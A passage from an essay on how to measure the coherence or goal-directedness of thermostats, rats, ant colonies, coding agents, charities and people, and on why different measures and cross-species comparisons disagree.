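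Suppose a start-up produces 95 units of value and could produce 100 if its staff made a few small changes. A large company produces 6,000 units and could produce 10,000. The start-up's relative coherence is 0.95 and the company's is 0.6, but the company successfully coordinates far more.

The commenter suggests looking for arbitrage between an entity's activities. If one division pays $50 to attract one more customer and another pays $200 for a similar customer, the company fails the test of equal marginal returns. Large companies probably have more such opportunities, if only because they have more parts. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might help or obstruct each other, while 100,000 form about 5 billion.

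A low relative score can mean either that parts obstruct each other or that they fail to help each other. One commenter gives the example of learning mathematics from a textbook without connecting it to anything learned before, which makes a person better at mathematics but less integrated. Another replies that the new knowledge doesn't damage the old, so this is a milder failing than parts working against each other. Similarly, two sales teams that never share what they learn about customers fail to help each other. If they undercut each other's prices, they obstruct each other, and the company would be better off with only one of them.

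The second commenter also pointed out that coordination takes effort that an entity might do better to spend on its goals. Suppose two departments use separate payment systems, both of which the company will replace in three years. Merging them would cost $5 million and save $1 million a year, so the company should leave them alone. An observer who ignores the cost of merging will count this sensible decision as incoherence.

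Other commenters objected that AI companies are trying to build systems that complete long projects and solve new problems by combining many steps, which seems to require more coherence as the systems improve. But those tasks mainly require absolute coherence, so a system could come to carry out much larger projects while wasting a growing share of what its parts could do together, as Google may have done.

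## The same entities under different measures

Whether Google has become more coherent as it has grown depends on the measure. To see how often the measures disagree, we can apply all of them to five entities, each with a fixed goal:

- a thermostat that should keep a room at 20 degrees
- a rat that has earned 500 pellets by pressing a lever and should get food it wants
- an ant colony that should move into the better of two nests
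- a language-model agent that should repair faulty software
- a medical charity that should save as many years of life as it can

In the table, "high" means more coherent by that measure. For repeated failures, it means the failures are alike, so error-incoherence is low. "Data" marks cells based on results for this kind of entity doing this task, and "related data" marks cells based on results for a similar entity or task. All other cells are based on reasoning. Robustness and sensitivity to value are separate tests, so each has its own row.

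| Measure | Thermostat | Overtrained rat | Ant colony | Coding agent | Medical charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | Undefined | Undefined | High (data) | High (related data) | High |
| How well the goal predicts behaviour (MEG) | High | High | Low (data) | High | Low (related data) |
| Use of ability | High | High | High (data) | High (related data) | Low (related data) |
| Likeness of failures | Low | High | Low | Low on long tasks (data) | Undefined |
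| Robustness to obstacles | High | High | High | High (related data) | High |
| Sensitivity to the goal's value | Undefined | Low (data) | High | Untested | Unclear (related data) |
| Share of resources | High | High | Low (related data) | High (related data) | High (related data) |

Only five of the 35 cells rest directly on data, and no entity gets the same result throughout.

### Where the results disagree most

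The thermostat does well on most rows, mainly because it can do little. If it decides every ten minutes whether to heat the room and always decides correctly, it gets the maximum MEG of 0.69 nats per decision, or about 100 a day. It uses all its ability because it has no way to use less. But a consistency test can't be applied, because a preference cycle needs at least three options and the thermostat has only on and off.

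The thermostat rates low for coherence on only one measure, error-incoherence, and that is because it is accurate. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 19.5 half the time and 20.5 the other half. The average is exactly right, so all the error is variance and error-incoherence is 1. A faulty thermostat that reads two degrees too high would keep the room at 17.5 degrees half the time and 18.5 the other half. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, which makes it far more coherent on this measure than the working thermostat.

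The rat scores low only on the devaluation test, because its lever pressing has become a habit. A second lever would let us test whether its choices are consistent, but the rats that Kosaki and Dickinson trained on two actions for different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation. Testing for one kind of coherence may therefore change the result for another.

The colony's score depends on what we compare it with. When one nest was dark and the other very bright, colonies chose the dark one 80 per cent of the time and lone ants 90 per cent. A success rate of 80 per cent gives a MEG of 0.19, only 28 per cent of the maximum for a two-way choice, so the colony's choices are weak evidence of a goal. But if the lone ants' success rate is a fair estimate of what the colony could achieve, the colony made fairly good use of its ability, at (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 75 per cent.

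Error-incoherence can't be calculated from the same 80 per cent figure alone. It is 0.8 if every colony has an 80 per cent chance of choosing well, but 0 if four colonies in five always choose well and the fifth never does. The table assumes that the colonies are alike.

The coding agent gets an enormous MEG because random typing almost never repairs a program. If we treat the whole repair as one decision, with success rate p for the agent and q for random typing, the score is

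p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is 0.7 and one random text in 10¹⁰⁰ would work, a single repair scores about 161 nats, more than the thermostat scores in a day.

How similar the agent's failures appear depends partly on how researchers score unfinished work. Hägele and colleagues limited each run to an hour and 250 messages, and scored a run that reached the limit as if the agent had changed nothing. Runs that timed out in different ways would therefore count as identical failures, which lowers error-incoherence. Task length also affects error-incoherence. The model o3-mini started with a lower score than o4-mini, but its score rose faster as runs got longer.

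The charity may spend 80 per cent of its money on programmes that save few lives per dollar. If it picks health programmes with as little regard to cost as Tengs found in American life-saving measures, it does no better than if it chose among them at random, so its MEG and its use of ability are both low. But almost any medical charity looks highly goal-directed when compared with random choice among everything money can buy.

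If the entities were scored by their share of high results, the thermostat and the overtrained rat would rank above the ant colony and the charity. This is a good reason not to combine the rows into a single score.

### What each measure assumes

Many of these disagreements come from what the measures take for granted.

| Measure | Goal | Boundary | Baseline | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | None, though budget tests assume that more is better | One chooser makes all the choices | Random choices, for comparison only | Assumes the entity can tell the options apart |
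| MEG | Supplied, or the best fit from a permitted class | Everything outside the entity is a fixed environment | Uniform random choice | Not separated from pursuit of the goal |
| Use of ability | Supplied | The same system does the parts and the whole task | Random actions, though comparisons with peers often have none | Estimated from separate skills, peers or theory |
| Likeness of failures | Supplied as a right answer | Must include whatever makes the attempts differ | None | Changes the score through the success rate |
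| Robustness to obstacles | Supplied, so that the observer knows which changes leave it intact | The obstacle is outside the entity | The entity's own earlier performance | Finding a way round counts as pursuit of the goal |
| Sensitivity to the goal's value | Proposed by the observer, then tested | The outcome must lose its value to the entity itself | A control group whose reward keeps its value | Assumes the entity can connect the loss of value with its action |
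| Share of resources | Supplied | Depends on whose resources count | None | Ignored |

Only the measure of ability is designed to remove the effect of capability. The other measures can change when an entity becomes more capable, even if it pursues its goal in the same way. This matters for a question on which published results seem to conflict.

### Do more capable entities behave more coherently?

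In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in the preferences of more capable language models, which suggests the opposite. Hägele and colleagues found that as models got larger, their failures became more alike on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

Preference tests and error-incoherence can give opposite results for the same improvement. Suppose a model picks the higher-ranked option in any pair with probability p, and that this option is also the right answer.

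| p | Share of triples with a cycle | Error-incoherence | MEG per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.49 |

As p rises, the model becomes more coherent when measured by cycles and MEG, but less coherent when measured by error-incoherence. It follows the same ranking throughout.

Real results are less tidy because success rates differ between questions. Hägele and colleagues found that, on the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the Qwen3 models grew, so variance made up more of the error even as the total error shrank.

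In the experiments, weak and strong models answer the same questions, but raters in the survey consider everything an entity does, and more capable entities usually do more. Google has more projects that can conflict with each other than a start-up does, but it might still choose more consistently between two options in a test.

These differences explain only part of the conflict. One of the survey's wordings asked about a consistent set of goals, which is close to what preference tests measure. Raters judged the cleverer machine-learning models to be less coherent, but the preference tests suggest they are more coherent. On the consistency of goals, measured choices seem better evidence than impressions, though the survey covered an earlier generation of models.

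Position bias may explain part of the trend that Wang and colleagues found in models' preferences. The trend does not depend on a single index of capability, since they repeated their comparisons with six others. They also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate coherence in the preferences that models reveal through their choices.

It is also unclear whether failures on hard tasks become more scattered as models get larger, because the results varied between model families. Researchers could learn more by applying every measure to the same models, but so far the main studies have tested mostly different ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model that both Wang and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues tested, and neither team tested any of the three commercial models that Hägele and colleagues used.

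### Do different measures agree about the same people?

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with those from other methods of measuring the same trait. It has *discriminant validity* if its correlations with measures of other traits are lower. They also warned that two scores may correlate only because they come from the same method. For example, someone who tends to agree with every statement may score high on two unrelated questionnaires.

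Measures of choice consistency agree well when researchers calculate them from the same choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of indices, including the critical cost efficiency index and the money pump index. However, *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) argues that the efficiency index is hard to interpret and can disagree with other plausible measures.

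That study also compared how consistently 1,055 people made choices in an experiment about risk and in a supermarket. On each of four indices, consistency in one setting had almost no correlation with consistency in the other.

Inaccurate tests can hide a real relationship. If a test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people, then

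expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

With 1,055 people, a correlation above about 0.05 would have been significant at the 10 per cent level, and none of the correlations was significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, both tests would have to be more than three-quarters noise to produce this result, even allowing for sampling error. Supermarket data may be very noisy, but a strong general trait of consistency looks unlikely.

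Measures based on different standards can agree weakly even within one setting. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) compared the efficiency index with a score for how nearly people's choices fit expected utility, which weighs each prize by its probability. The correlations in three samples were 0.18, 0.11 and 0.35, where positive values mean agreement. People whose choices were far from expected utility varied widely in their efficiency indices. This makes sense because people can be perfectly consistent and still handle risk badly, like someone who puts every point in one account.

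*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) compared two tests of goal-directedness in the same people. In one test, participants learned which of two keys opened each of six boxes with different prizes inside. The researchers then announced that two of the prizes had lost their value and showed the closed boxes in quick succession. On average, participants tried to open 82 per cent of the boxes with valuable prizes and 16 per cent of those with worthless ones. Each person's score was their first percentage minus their second.

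In the other test, participants made two choices in a row to win money. Each option in the first choice led to its usual pair of second options 70 per cent of the time and to the other pair 30 per cent of the time. Suppose someone wins after their first choice leads to the less likely pair. They will make the same first choice again if they just repeat what worked, but they will switch if they use a model of the task, because the other first option leads to the winning pair more often.

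Devaluation scores correlated at 0.43 with model-based choice among the 25 people Sjoerds and colleagues included. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.7. Devaluation scores correlated just as strongly with a test of visual memory (0.43), and nearly as much with a test of intelligence (0.36). These results are poor evidence of discriminant validity, because the test of goal-directedness may partly measure memory.

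The correlation with model-based choice also came mainly from people who opened more of the boxes with valuable prizes. Model-based choice was not significantly related to how often people avoided the worthless prizes, even though that is the behaviour a devaluation test is supposed to detect.

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, had found a stronger correlation of 0.71, but among only 13 men. They devalued a food by letting the men eat it until full. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, a single task included both tests, and people who relied more on model-based learning were more sensitive to devaluation. This supports a link between the two, but measuring both in the same task may have made the link look stronger than it is.

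Everitt and colleagues found that their score ranked language models in roughly the same order on all four block tasks. They also found no strong relationship between the score and skill at the separate parts of the tasks, which is some evidence of discriminant validity. But they gave no correlations between the score and their two tests of persistence, and every test used blocks. The number of readings a model took matched the ranking much less well when they used the mean instead of the median. Ideally, they would like the score tested on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

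Even two scores from the same runs can move in opposite directions. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on one of two equally short routes, a larger share of their model's moves were correct (76.0 per cent, against 74.3 without the key), but it reached the goal less often. The differences were small, but an observer could use them to argue either that the key helped the model or that it distracted it.

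### Does a test measure the same thing in everyone?

A test that works well for people may measure something else in a machine. *Measurement invariance* requires it to work in the same way for every group. If X is the score and ξ is the trait, then

P(X | ξ, group) = P(X | ξ).

Measurement invariance requires that two entities with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests to evaluate AI, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

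A weaker form of invariance permits weaker comparisons. In a common model, the score on question i is

X_i = τ_i + λ_iξ + ε_i,

where τ_i is a starting level, λ_i is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. *Metric invariance* requires only that the λs be the same in both groups. Thermometers in Celsius and kelvin are like this, because a rise of 5 means the same on both but a reading of 20 does not. If a coherence measure had metric invariance between rats and companies, we could say whether a company's coherence had changed more than a rat's, but not which was more coherent.

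MEG probably fails even this weaker requirement, because the same rise in the success rate adds more to the score of an entity with more options.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's consistent answers to a personality test do not show that it has the trait the test measures in people. Similarly, a language model may get a high efficiency index by applying a rule it learned from economics textbooks, while a shopper gets one by knowing what she likes.

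Researchers can check for invariance between people and language models by giving many of each the same questions, but they can't do this for mice and government ministries because no set of questions suits both.

### The dispute over animal intelligence

Psychologists who compare intelligence across species have debated such problems for decades. Euan Macphail, in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. When one species did worse than another, it might have seen the stimuli less clearly, found the lever awkward or cared less about the reward.

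M. E. Bitterman suggested a partial solution in 1960. If hunger might explain why fish do worse than rats, researchers can test the fish at many levels of hunger. If the fish do worse at every level, hunger is probably not the reason. But this method excludes only one explanation at a time, and a sceptic can always suggest another.

The book review *Thinking Animals* notes that the same task may not be the same test for different species. In *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, Hahn and Rose (2020) propose comparing species on working memory, because it can be measured with simple procedures adapted to each species. Adapting a test makes it fairer, but it also makes it harder to show that two species took the same test.

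*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that researchers rarely use similar procedures for different species, especially when one species is human, and make almost no attempt to choose comparable individuals. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* adds that for many animal tests, nobody knows whether the same individuals would get similar results if tested again. A low correlation between two such tests may therefore mean only that the tests are imprecise.

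*The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* notes that researchers studying animal intelligence treat motivation as a confound because it affects performance. To measure coherence, we instead need to control for differences in ability, which we can do by adapting Bitterman's method to vary the difficulty of the task rather than the animals' hunger. If one mouse still finds less cheese than another when the cheese is in plain view, poor navigation is unlikely to be the reason.

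### Which comparisons are defensible

The safest comparison is between one entity and itself over time, because the goal, the boundary and the options can stay the same. A charity can track the share of its spending that goes to programmes if it classifies its costs the same way each year. The observer still has to check whether the entity's ability has changed and whether it has got used to the test. Successive versions of a language model are better treated as different entities of one kind, since developers may have changed almost everything between versions.

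Comparing entities of one kind on one task is defensible if the entities face the same options, have the same information and get similar scores when tested again. Even then, one model may compare two answers while another always picks the first, so the observer needs to check for such differences before interpreting the scores. Conclusions should also be limited to the task tested, since the results from the 1,055 shoppers suggest that one experiment is not enough to call someone a consistent person.

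Only narrow comparisons between entities of different kinds are defensible. Ant colonies chose the dark nest less often than lone ants did, and people earned more than language models in the simulated shop. Each finding compares results on a shared task but doesn't show which entity pursued its goal more coherently.

We can also ask the same yes-or-no question about different kinds of entity, such as whether they work less for an outcome that has lost its value. We could compare a rat, a person and a coding agent each with a control group of its own kind, so the answers would not need a common scale. We would need a common scale to say that a ministry is less coherent than a mouse, and none exists yet.
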